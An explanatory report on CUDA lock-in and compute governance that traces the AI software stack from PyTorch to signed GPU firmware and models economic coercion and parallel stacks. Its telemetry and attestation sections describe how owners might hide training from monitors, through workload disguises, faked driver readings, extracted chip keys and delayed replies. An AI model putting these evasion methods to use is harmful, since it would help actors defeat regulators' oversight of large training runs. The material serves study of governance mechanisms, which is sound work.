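# Software Lock-in and Compute Governance: Oversight Through CUDA and the Risk of Parallel Stacks

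## What is the AI software stack, and what is compute governance?

An AI software stack is the set of programs between an AI model and the chip that does its arithmetic. Developers write the model in a framework, most often PyTorch, and the layers underneath (libraries of ready-made routines, a compiler, a driver, firmware) turn it into instructions for the hardware. On chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, most of those lower layers belong to CUDA, a platform Nvidia released in 2007. CUDA is free, but its source code is closed and it works only with Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

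Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or observing the computing hardware it needs. Governments have so far done this mainly by restricting who can buy chips. They could also intervene through the software on those chips, and how promising that is depends on who controls each layer of the software.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one table of numbers by another. In PyTorch, a developer writes this as `torch.matmul(A, B)`. The line is in Python, which is far too slow to do the multiplication itself, so it calls faster code underneath.

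Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows a different operation, logaddexp, through steps that most PyTorch operations share. More than twenty intermediate functions can run between the Python line and the code that computes the answer. An automatically generated function first checks the inputs and converts them from Python objects to C++ ones. The dispatcher then picks a route based on the device that holds the data, the number format, the memory layout and whether the model is in training. During training, an extra layer records what PyTorch will later need to compute gradients, the values used to correct the model as it learns. The route ends at the backend, the code for one kind of device.

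All of this is open source. Meta's AI lab started PyTorch in 2016. A foundation under the Linux Foundation has governed it since 2022, with members including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei. A user can change any line of PyTorch or write the model in another framework, such as Google's JAX.

On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch, which is open source, then hands the multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library of linear algebra routines. cuBLAS contains many kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip) for different number formats and matrix shapes. The cloud company CloudRift recorded which kernels ran when PyTorch multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on an RTX 5090 card. With 32-bit numbers, cuBLAS ran a kernel for the chip's general arithmetic units, and with 16-bit numbers it ran one for the tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices. Carmody's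 *PyTorch model(x) to GPU* explains that simpler operations skip the library and go straight to CUDA's runtime, the component that launches kernels. Users can also bypass cuBLAS by writing their own kernels, but they then have to match years of Nvidia's tuning.

Anyone who writes a kernel needs a compiler. Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* follows a program that adds two lists of about a million numbers, and the steps are the same for a matrix kernel. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, first produces PTX, an instruction set for an imaginary chip with unlimited registers. A second tool, ptxas, then translates the PTX into machine code for a specific generation of chip. Nvidia has already compiled the kernels in cuBLAS. A program can also include a copy of its PTX so that it can run on a newer chip, where the GPU driver translates the PTX when the program loads.

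The upper half of this process is open to competition. Other languages and compilers can generate PTX, as NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* notes, and then rely on Nvidia's tools for the last step. Replacing that last step is much harder because each machine instruction contains timing information for the chip's schedulers, and outsiders have learned what they know of its exact layout through reverse engineering. Engineers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly work "below CUDA" to get more out of their Nvidia chips, but programmers who do this usually write PTX and so still depend on Nvidia's translator.

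The next layer is the driver, which has two parts. A closed library called libcuda runs alongside the user's program, and a kernel module beneath it runs inside the operating system (this "kernel" is the core of Linux and is unrelated to the kernels above). To launch the multiplication, libcuda writes a batch of commands into memory, queues a pointer to them, and writes to a register called the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the commands, which include a descriptor that gives the locations of the machine code and its inputs, and the number of parallel copies to run. Circuits on the chip spread those copies over its processors. The RTX 4090 in Finn's example has 128 processors. Finn's small addition took about nine hundred calls into the kernel module, nearly all of them invisible to the programmer.

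Nvidia's driver documentation lists two versions of the kernel module, one proprietary and one with published source. Chips of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the published one. The parts of the driver outside the operating system's core are identical in both cases, and every component has to come from the same release. So although users can edit and rebuild the published module, they cannot pair it with an older or newer libcuda.

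The lowest layer of the stack is firmware, the code that runs on the GPU's own small controllers. One of these controllers, the GPU System Processor, starts up and manages the chip. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that the processor's firmware comes with the driver and runs by default. Nvidia supplies this firmware to Linux only as binary files, which total 62 megabytes for three generations of consumer cards, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for Nvidia cards, now loads the same files, so people who use it in place of Nvidia's driver still run Nvidia's firmware.

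Replacing the GPU's management firmware would be difficult. On Blackwell and on Hopper, the generation before it, a security processor inside the GPU starts first, from code fixed permanently in the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the driver then gives this processor the address of the next piece of firmware and a cryptographic signature. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts, then authenticates and launches the management firmware. An owner who wrote replacement firmware would have no valid signature for it.

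| Layer | On Nvidia chips | Source code | Can the user replace it? | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Open | Yes | MindSpore or PyTorch |
| Backend | PyTorch's CUDA backend | Open | Yes | torch_npu plugin |
| Library | cuBLAS and others | Closed | Yes, usually at a cost in speed | CANN |
| Compiler | nvcc, ptxas | Closed | Down to PTX | CANN |
| Driver | libcuda and kernel modules | Modules open, libcuda closed | Modules only, within one release | Huawei's Ascend driver |
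| Firmware | GSP and other controllers | Closed | No, the chip checks signatures | Huawei's Ascend firmware |
| Chip | Nvidia GPU | – | By buying another chip | Ascend |

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has a counterpart at every level of the stack. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* places Huawei's CANN platform at the level of CUDA and its MindSpore framework at the level of PyTorch. The plugin torch_npu lets developers keep using PyTorch and run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. It connects through an interface that PyTorch provides for new hardware. Because Huawei maintains the plugin outside PyTorch's main code, changes to PyTorch can break it without anyone noticing at first. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source the CANN toolkit. Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips also have their own software stacks.

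### Nvidia's share of the world's AI chips

Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity, according to *Stack battles* (2026) by Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. Bruegel's figures are based on data from the research group Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm Epoch AI's own estimate that Nvidia holds over 60 percent of total computing capacity. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through late 2025 add up to about 9.5 million Nvidia chips out of 20.7 million, or 46 percent, and to 63 percent of capacity. Google follows with about 17 percent of capacity, Amazon with 10 and Huawei with about 4.

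The two shares differ because Nvidia's chips are, on average, more powerful. Epoch AI converts every chip into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, based on the chip's specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, a Google TPU v5e equals a fifth of an H100 and an Nvidia B200 equals about two and a half. Real performance can differ from the specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that in most of its 90 percent intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. The figures count chips sold, including some that are not yet running.

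Dependence on CUDA is therefore widespread, but Google is a large exception. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and nearly four fifths of that is in TPUs. Bruegel argues that companies with their own chips still largely rely on PyTorch and CUDA to reach a broad market. That may well be true for outside customers, whose code already runs on Nvidia's chips, but most of Google's own capacity would keep working without CUDA.

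### Compute governance and export controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". The case for governing AI through its hardware is that compute is easier to control than the other two. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, anyone can easily copy them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A chip is a physical object that two companies cannot use at the same moment, and whoever holds it can cut others off by unplugging it.

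Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Regulators can count chips and compare their specifications, which they cannot do with talent or ideas. Few companies can make these chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC depends on. Control over compute could let a government see who is building what, influence who gets to build it, or enforce rules against dangerous projects. It is less effective against small, specialised models that are dangerous but need little hardware, and better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given capability.

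States have used export controls more forcefully than any other form of compute governance. These controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most of them. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. The original rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of communication between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the communication test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that H800 sales ended in the last quarter of 2023 and H20 sales began in the next quarter. Epoch counts each H800 as one H100 and each H20 as about 15 percent of one. BIS has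 revised its rules several times since.

These controls govern who may receive a shipment of chips, and a licence can set conditions on resale or use. But unless an inspector visits or the owner reports, the exporting government does not learn whether the buyer meets those conditions, or where the chips are a year later and who is using them. Many users never own a chip, since renting from a cloud company is more common. Locating the data centre gives the government only part of this information. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite image of the building does not identify the models inside, and that identifying them would require the owner to monitor the machines, separate AI work from everything else, and pass on information that customers may regard as private.

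Software operates inside the machine, where outside observers cannot see. The driver handles every kernel launch, and the firmware manages the chip for as long as it has power. But the argument for compute governance assumes that code escapes control, and this software is code too. Nvidia's stack is a partial exception because it is tied to physical chips, which can be counted. CUDA is of little use without an Nvidia chip, and the chip will not start management firmware that fails its signature check. The vendor therefore decides what code may run at that lowest layer, even on a machine it sold years ago.

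This dependence raises two questions. The first is whether it permits oversight, that is, whether a government, a chip maker or an AI lab could use the software to learn what chips are doing, or to prevent some uses, against the chip owner's wishes. The second is whether such use would end the dependence. Customers who distrust Nvidia's software have a reason to build or buy a parallel stack, a set of chips and software that works without Nvidia's products or consent. Sastry and colleagues already count decoupling among the risks of compute governance. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A reporting feature that reveals almost nothing could still drive buyers away if they took it for a back door, and an effective one could drive away nobody if they found leaving CUDA worse than staying.

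## What ties developers to CUDA, and how much leverage does that give?

Conditions attached to CUDA work only if users would rather accept them than leave. That choice depends on the switching cost, which is the money, time and performance lost in moving to another stack, and on the outside option, which is what the user could achieve there. Both also influence how early users start preparing to leave, so they affect how well oversight could work and how likely parallel stacks are.

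### Why developers stay

The software that Nvidia and its customers have written for Nvidia's chips since 2007 makes those chips much harder to replace. Much of it consists of tuned libraries. Nvidia supplies cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for other common neural-network operations, and NCCL for moving data between chips. NCCL matters most in large training runs, where thousands of chips exchange results at every step. A rival chip with the same peak speed can train a model more slowly because its libraries leave more of that speed unused.

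Existing code ties some teams to CUDA more than others. A team that writes ordinary PyTorch has few lines that mention CUDA, which is why Bruegel credits Huawei's torch_npu plugin with reducing the biggest single obstacle to switching. Frontier labs also write their own kernels, tuned to a particular chip's memory and connections, and their scripts for launching jobs and recovering from failures are written for Nvidia machines. These labs have the most code to replace, although they also have the most engineers who can do that work.

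Those engineers mostly learned their trade on CUDA. A company that changes platform has to retrain them or hire from a smaller pool, and some engineers may be reluctant to specialise in a system that few other employers use.

When a model's error suddenly jumps during training, the cause may be the data, the team's own code, a faulty chip or a kernel that computes the wrong answer. CUDA has mature debugging tools for narrowing this down, and other users have often hit the same fault and described it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so engineers who use it have to treat every layer as a possible cause.

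Libraries, tools and the supply of trained staff all improve as more people use CUDA. More developers write more optimised code, which makes Nvidia's chips more useful and increases sales, and those sales attract more developers. A new platform struggles to start this cycle because it has too few users to attract developers and too little software to attract users.

### The economics of lock-in

Economists described such cycles before CUDA existed. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur modeled buyers who arrive one at a time in random order, some preferring technology A and others B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more useful to later buyers. Suppose some developers rate a rival platform 10 points above CUDA, and each user adds half a point to the platform they choose. Once CUDA is more than 20 users ahead, even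 these developers choose it, and so does everyone who arrives later.

A chance run of early buyers can therefore decide which product wins the market, even if it isn't the better one. This depends on the product continuing to gain value as more people adopt it. If additional users eventually add nothing, people who prefer the rival strongly enough will still choose it.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later countered that there was little good evidence that rival keyboards were faster. The same doubt applies to CUDA. If developers stay because CUDA is better, a rival has to match its quality. But if they stay because everyone else does, a government that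 can move many of them at once might succeed with a merely adequate product.

Buyers also join the network they expect to become large, which helps to make it large, as Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). They found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Nvidia and Huawei fit this pattern, since CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips and Huawei maintains a plugin for the framework that most of Nvidia's customers use.

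Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) distinguishes switching costs, which tie buyers to their own earlier choices, from network effects, which tie them to the choices of others. A rich lab can pay to rewrite its own kernels, but it cannot as easily replace the work of thousands of outside developers unless it is large enough to maintain a whole stack or can persuade others to switch too. The survey also describes how vendors commonly offer new customers a bargain, then charge more once leaving has become expensive. Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns its money on the hardware, with margins that Bruegel puts at 70 to 80 percent. Some of that margin reflects fast chips and short supply, so it does not measure lock-in alone.

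### What a move to Ascend costs

In August 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported on why Chinese labs still train their best models on Nvidia chips. One researcher it quoted estimated that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026).

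With a 50 percent surcharge, a project that costs 100 on Nvidia chips breaks even on Ascend only if it would cost about 67 before the surcharge, or a third less. If chips account for half of the budget and nothing else gets cheaper, the chips have to cost two thirds less.

If a lab pays the surcharge just once, on the first of five equal projects, costs need to be only about 9 percent lower across all five. Even if a subsidy covers the extra cost, a project that would have taken six months still takes nine, and competitors may release a better model in the meantime.

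The work needed to migrate a model varies widely. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, a university summary of the same newspaper report, gives about one extra month for an open model such as DeepSeek's and more than six months for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it classes as closed. The ChinaTechNews account puts a difficult migration at roughly ten engineers for over half a year and attributes the difficulty to missing source code. That explanation fits an outside company better than the lab that made the model, which has its own code but lacks help from outsiders who have already ported the model.

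These are informed guesses by individuals, and they are hard to reconcile. Ten engineers for half a year is five engineer-years of work, which would cost a few million dollars even at very high salaries. Half the cost of a frontier training run can be many times that. If both estimates describe the same kind of project, most of the extra expense has to come from slower training, failed runs and idle chips rather than from rewriting code.

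It is much easier to switch away from CUDA for running a finished model than for training one. Chinese companies already run DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 on chips from Huawei and Alibaba. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that domestic suppliers had taken more than half of the Chinese AI chip market, while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models. However, the food-delivery company Meituan said it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

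### The labs that moved most of their work

Google and Anthropic show that a frontier lab can leave CUDA for most purposes. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia chips for some of its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's TPUs, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. Anthropic also started on Nvidia chips, but by 2025 it had moved most of its computing elsewhere and was optimising its training for Amazon's Trainium, while still using some TPUs and Nvidia chips.

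Just Security infers that Chinese labs, which have political reasons to leave, can probably do the same. But the two American labs had unusual advantages. Google designs the TPU and writes much of its software. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and want large customers for their chips, so they had good reason to help it switch. Both labs could also get competitive chips in large numbers and keep using Nvidia's until the new systems worked. Huawei has similar reasons to help a Chinese lab, but it has fewer and weaker chips to offer.

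Both labs remain within reach of American law because Google and Amazon are US companies, which the government can regulate as it does Nvidia. Switching from CUDA to TPUs weakens Nvidia's hold on a lab but leaves the US government's largely intact, while switching to Huawei's Ascend chips weakens both.

### Surveillance and denial

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments gain power from private networks of this kind. They argue that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. A challenger has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together. Companies build these hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over one can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

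To gain leverage from a network, a state needs suitable domestic institutions as well as jurisdiction. In financial messaging, where most international banks use the Belgian-based network SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut other countries off. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

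CUDA is an unusual hub because its programs run on the customer's machine and send Nvidia nothing about the model being trained. Bank messages, by contrast, pass through SWIFT's own computers. Nvidia therefore earns a steady income from its central position but learns little about what its customers do. To change that, someone would have to add reporting to the software, and customers would have to leave it switched on.

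CUDA is better suited to denying access, though this works slowly. Just Security compares AI chips to generators, whose maker does not control what they power once they are running. Existing versions of CUDA would keep working on chips a customer already owns. A cut-off would mainly block new chips, new CUDA versions and technical support, so its effect would grow each year as the customer fell further behind.

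### A model of coercion and fragmentation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the trade-off mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their main example is financial services, but they argue that the model also applies to other sectors in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In the model, one country, the hegemon, sells a service that improves with use anywhere in the world, while every other country has a home alternative that improves only with domestic use.

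Governments move first by taxing or subsidising their own firms' use of the two services. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the firm must accept a demand or lose the service. The demand can be a payment, a political concession or a change in what the firm buys. Finally, the firms decide whether to accept, and production takes place.

Let V be what a firm earns with the hegemon's service and V₀ what it could earn without it. The firm accepts a demand that costs it T as long as

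V − T ≥ V₀.

The most the hegemon can extract is therefore V − V₀. It can widen this gap by making its own service more attractive or the alternative worse, so it encourages heavier use of its service and discourages use of the alternative. For oversight, T would be the burden of compliance, such as the work of reporting and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

Other governments foresee the demand. If the hegemon will take everything above V₀, a country gains nothing from using the foreign service, and using it deprives the home alternative of users who would have improved it. In the basic model, the country's best response is to ban the foreign service and subsidise its own. The hegemon then has no power left, and everyone is worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme result. In less extreme cases, one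 country's withdrawal can still encourage others to withdraw, which they call a "fragmentation doom loop".

The hegemon can avoid some of this by credibly committing to take only a small share of V. Other countries then keep using the service, and both sides do better than under full separation. For CUDA, this favours a narrow reporting rule with legal limits over a general power to cut customers off.

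Several assumptions make the model's hegemon stronger than Nvidia or the US government would be. In the model, each target is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off, whereas Nvidia would lose a great deal of revenue if it cut off a large cloud company. Targets can also build a replacement only before they are threatened. That is realistic over months but less so over several years, during which a lab's existing Nvidia chips would keep running.

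In another paper, about whom a hegemon should threaten, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that pressure on private firms works best when a demand burdens the firm little and benefits the hegemon a lot. Safety reporting could meet both conditions if it revealed dangerous training runs without revealing how a lab builds its models.

### How leverage depends on market share

In the model, the hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches control of the whole supply. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 95 percent of an input and controlling 85 percent, because the extra 10 percent left to other suppliers can give a medium-sized country a workable alternative.

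A standard formula shows the effect. If buyers can partly replace one supplier's product with another's, losing a supplier that receives a share s of their spending multiplies the cost of what they need by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers swap one product for the other. The figures below use ε = 3, a value chosen for illustration, not an estimate for AI chips. They also use shares of world computing capacity, from Epoch AI's data, in place of shares of one buyer's spending.

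| Supply that the buyer loses | Share | Cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the supply | 50% | 1.4 |
| Nvidia | 63% | 1.6 |
| Clayton and colleagues' lower case | 85% | 2.6 |
| Nvidia, Google and Amazon together | 90% | 3.2 |
| Clayton and colleagues' higher case | 95% | 4.5 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia acting alone has only modest power over an average buyer. The US government, acting through all three American suppliers, could have roughly twice as much. But this power varies widely between users. A lab whose training runs entirely on CUDA has more to lose than one that already splits its work between platforms, even if both rent from the same cloud company.

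### When would a target build its own stack?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the CUDA stack is worth 100 to a lab after the lab has paid for it, and that the lab's best alternative is worth 60. Under threat of losing access, the lab would accept demands that reduce the stack's value to it by up to 40. If the demands go further, the lab does better by switching.

The lab can spend 10 in advance on porting its software, which raises the outside option to 85. If the cut-off comes, the preparation saves 25. If it never comes, the lab has spent 10 for nothing. With p as the probability of a cut-off, porting pays when

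p × 25 > 10,

or when p exceeds 40 percent. Once the lab has ported, the most that a threat can extract falls from 40 to 15.

If porting costs only 3, the threshold drops to 3/25, or 12 percent, so a lab responds to much weaker signs of danger. The calculation is the same if the hegemon uses the threat to extract the full amount and never carries it out, because the lab is again left with its outside option, either 60 or 85.

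A small demand, by contrast, doesn't in itself give a lab a reason to port. Suppose a reporting rule costs the lab 5. The lab would accept the rule whether its outside option was worth 60 or 85, so porting wouldn't spare it the rule. A mild rule provokes a parallel stack only if it makes the lab expect something worse. Suppose the rule raises the lab's estimate of the chance of a cut-off from 10 to 15 percent. The lab would then start porting if that cost 3, but not if it cost 10.

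Porting also costs a lab less when others have already done some of the work. In the example, if one lab spends 10, the next may spend closer to 3. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries, which other labs can now build on. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027.

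Nvidia's price increases use up the same 40 that oversight depends on, because each one reduces what a customer would lose by leaving. If Nvidia raised its prices by another 30, the stack would be worth 70 to the lab, and a reporting rule that cost the lab more than 10 would make it leave. A government that wants to attach demanding conditions to CUDA would therefore prefer lower prices than Nvidia does.

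### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats a parallel stack only as insurance against a cut-off, but governments also build them for other reasons. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) makes a related criticism of Farrell and Newman for explaining a target's response by its position in the network rather than its internal politics. A government may want a national chip industry for prestige, or because officials and local companies benefit from one. It would then pay for porting even if it thought a cut-off impossible.

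Industrial policy has a similar effect. Governments in Clayton and colleagues' model subsidise the home alternative even without a hegemon, to help it reach an efficient scale, but the 40 percent threshold does not account for this motive. In China, the state supports domestic chips with subsidies, cheap energy and preferences in public purchasing. Zafar, in *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*, cites a newspaper report that publicly funded data centres have to use at least 50 percent domestic chips. A data centre under that rule has to make Ascend or another Chinese chip work, whether or not its operators worry about American threats. Growth in Huawei's software is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that pressure through CUDA caused it.

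Limits on chip production hold parallel stacks back. The basic model assumes that the home alternative never runs short, but Huawei's chips do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's annual output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the main bottleneck. If the lab in the example could get only a fifth of the Ascend chips it wanted, spending 10 on porting might raise its outside option by only 5 instead of 25. Porting would then cost more than it saved even if a cut-off were certain. If porting cost 3, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off were above 60 percent.

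Restrictions on Nvidia's chips also reduce the leverage, because a lab that cannot buy new ones has less to lose. If export controls had already lowered the value of the CUDA stack from 100 to 70, a threat to remove the rest could extract only 10. Bruegel notes that Nvidia has largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei. A threat would therefore mainly affect the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs can still use, and those labs would be most exposed in frontier training.

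## At which points could the software be made to report or limit use?

A lab that would lose a lot by leaving CUDA might accept a reporting rule or a limit on use. Someone would still have to build either one into a layer of the software where the lab could not easily remove it.

How hard it is to make the software report or limit use depends on who controls the machine. A customer who rents chips controls the programs it runs on them, while the cloud company controls the operating system, the driver and the hardware. An owner controls everything except what the chip itself protects. The table assumes an uncooperative owner, which is the harder case. A signing key is a secret number used to sign a message so that others can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it runs.

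| Point of control | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the signing key | What the owner can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | Every operation and the size of its inputs | A log of training runs | Nobody, or the owner | The hook and the log |
| Library licence check | A licence and a request for a calculation | The result or a refusal | Nvidia | The whole library |
| Driver telemetry | Readings of power, memory and load | A report to the vendor or regulator | Nobody, unless the hardware signs | The report, or its accuracy |
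| Attestation | A random challenge | The chip's identity and firmware version | The chip, with Nvidia vouching for it | Only the reply |
| Firmware licence | A licence for one chip | Permission to run for a set time | The regulator for licences, Nvidia for firmware | Nothing, without a security flaw or physical attack |
| Hardware throttle | A signed trigger | A slower chip | Whoever the designers authorise | Nothing, without altering the chip |

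### Frameworks and libraries

PyTorch handles more information about a model than any layer below it. Its dispatcher receives every operation along with the size of the tables involved, and the layer that prepares for gradients is active during training. A hook, which is code that runs whenever a chosen function does, could use the table sizes to count arithmetic operations and the gradient layer's activity to help identify training. For example, multiplying two 2,048 by 2,048 tables takes about 17 billion arithmetic operations (2 × 2,048³). A hook could add up these counts across a cluster and report when a training run passed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

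But PyTorch is open source, so the owner can delete the hook and train as before. The owner could also leave the hook in place and edit the log. Signing the log would not help, because the key would be stored on the same machine.

A hook is therefore useful mainly for labs that are willing to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers supply themselves. A standard hook could make those figures easier to produce and compare, but they would still come from the developers.

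Nvidia could go a layer lower and put a licence check in cuBLAS, its closed library for matrix multiplication. The library would run large jobs only if it found a licence file signed by Nvidia. The owner could not forge the file, but could keep an older copy of cuBLAS or use kernels from elsewhere. Replacement kernels would slow the owner's jobs only to the extent that they were slower than Nvidia's. Frontier labs already write many of their own kernels, so the labs that a safety regulator would most want to oversee would probably lose the least speed.

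### Telemetry from the driver

The driver handles every kernel launch, so reporting from there would cover kernels from any source. It also gives access to the chip's readings of power, temperature and memory use. To test what these reveal, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of them once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describes a classifier they trained to judge whether each run was training a model or doing something else, such as running a finished model or mining cryptocurrency. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and it was nearly as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

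Training stands out from running a finished model because it takes more computation for the same amount of text. In both cases the chip computes the model's answer, but in training it also computes how to correct the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing the answer. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with other work or leaving the chip idle at intervals. When they spread training over several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it, even with disguises that were new to it. It did worst against an evader who had studied its inner workings, catching between 43 and 87 percent of new disguises of that kind. Large-scale training so far looks harder to hide than small experiments, but the test used machines with at most eight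 GPUs, and frontier runs use thousands.

The classifier also flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. At that rate, a data centre running finished models on 10,000 chips would produce about 300 false alarms. A regulator would have to look for patterns across a cluster or over several hours before accusing anyone.

These results all assume that the readings are genuine, but an owner who controls the driver can fake them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for chip hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them with a key the owner cannot access, and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Without these protections, driver telemetry is mainly useful to a cloud company monitoring its tenants, who cannot alter the driver.

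Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the driver. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) infers activity from how a chip responds to timed calculations and memory tests, which requires no trusted firmware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses an inspector-owned probe to measure current in a GPU's power supply. The researchers recorded 1,610 traces, including 680 from attempts to disguise the workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places the observation point on the network link between the data centre and the outside world. A probe or network monitor doesn't depend on Nvidia's software, but the data centre's owner has to let someone install it.

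### Attestation of chip and software

Attestation uses a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and a summary of the firmware it has started, and the verifier confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that their machines are in the expected state.

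The same method can cover software higher up. In *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a developer trained a model. The records rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. The processor signs a record of the programs loaded into this area and the data they use.

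With such a record, a lab could prove that an unmodified reporting hook ran during a particular job, but not that the lab ran no other jobs on different machines. Nothing would stop the lab from using software without the hook. Nvidia's version also worked only within a single server when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025.

Physical access is a further problem because engineers designed the H100's protections for cloud companies with many customers, not for hostile owners. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key and use it to impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

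### Location from signal delay

An attested reply can also show roughly where a chip is. In a typical fibre-optic cable, light travels at about 200,000 km per second, the figure given by IETF (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards. That is 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server at a known location sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply t milliseconds later. The signal has travelled at most 200t km, there and back, so the distance d between server and chip is at most half of that:

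d ≤ 200t / 2 = 100t km.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 ms, it is within 500 km of that server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within 20 ms rules out a chip there. If the owner used a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond, a 5 ms reply would still put the chip within 750 km.

The test can rule places out, but it cannot show that a chip has left the country, because a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away. Cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, and an owner can hold back the reply to make the chip seem farther away. A chip next door to the Singapore server might take 30 ms to answer, which proves only that it is within 3,000 km of the server. Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply can reduce the effect of accidental delays. An unsigned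 design note, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 attempts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that combining the limits from several servers can narrow the area further.

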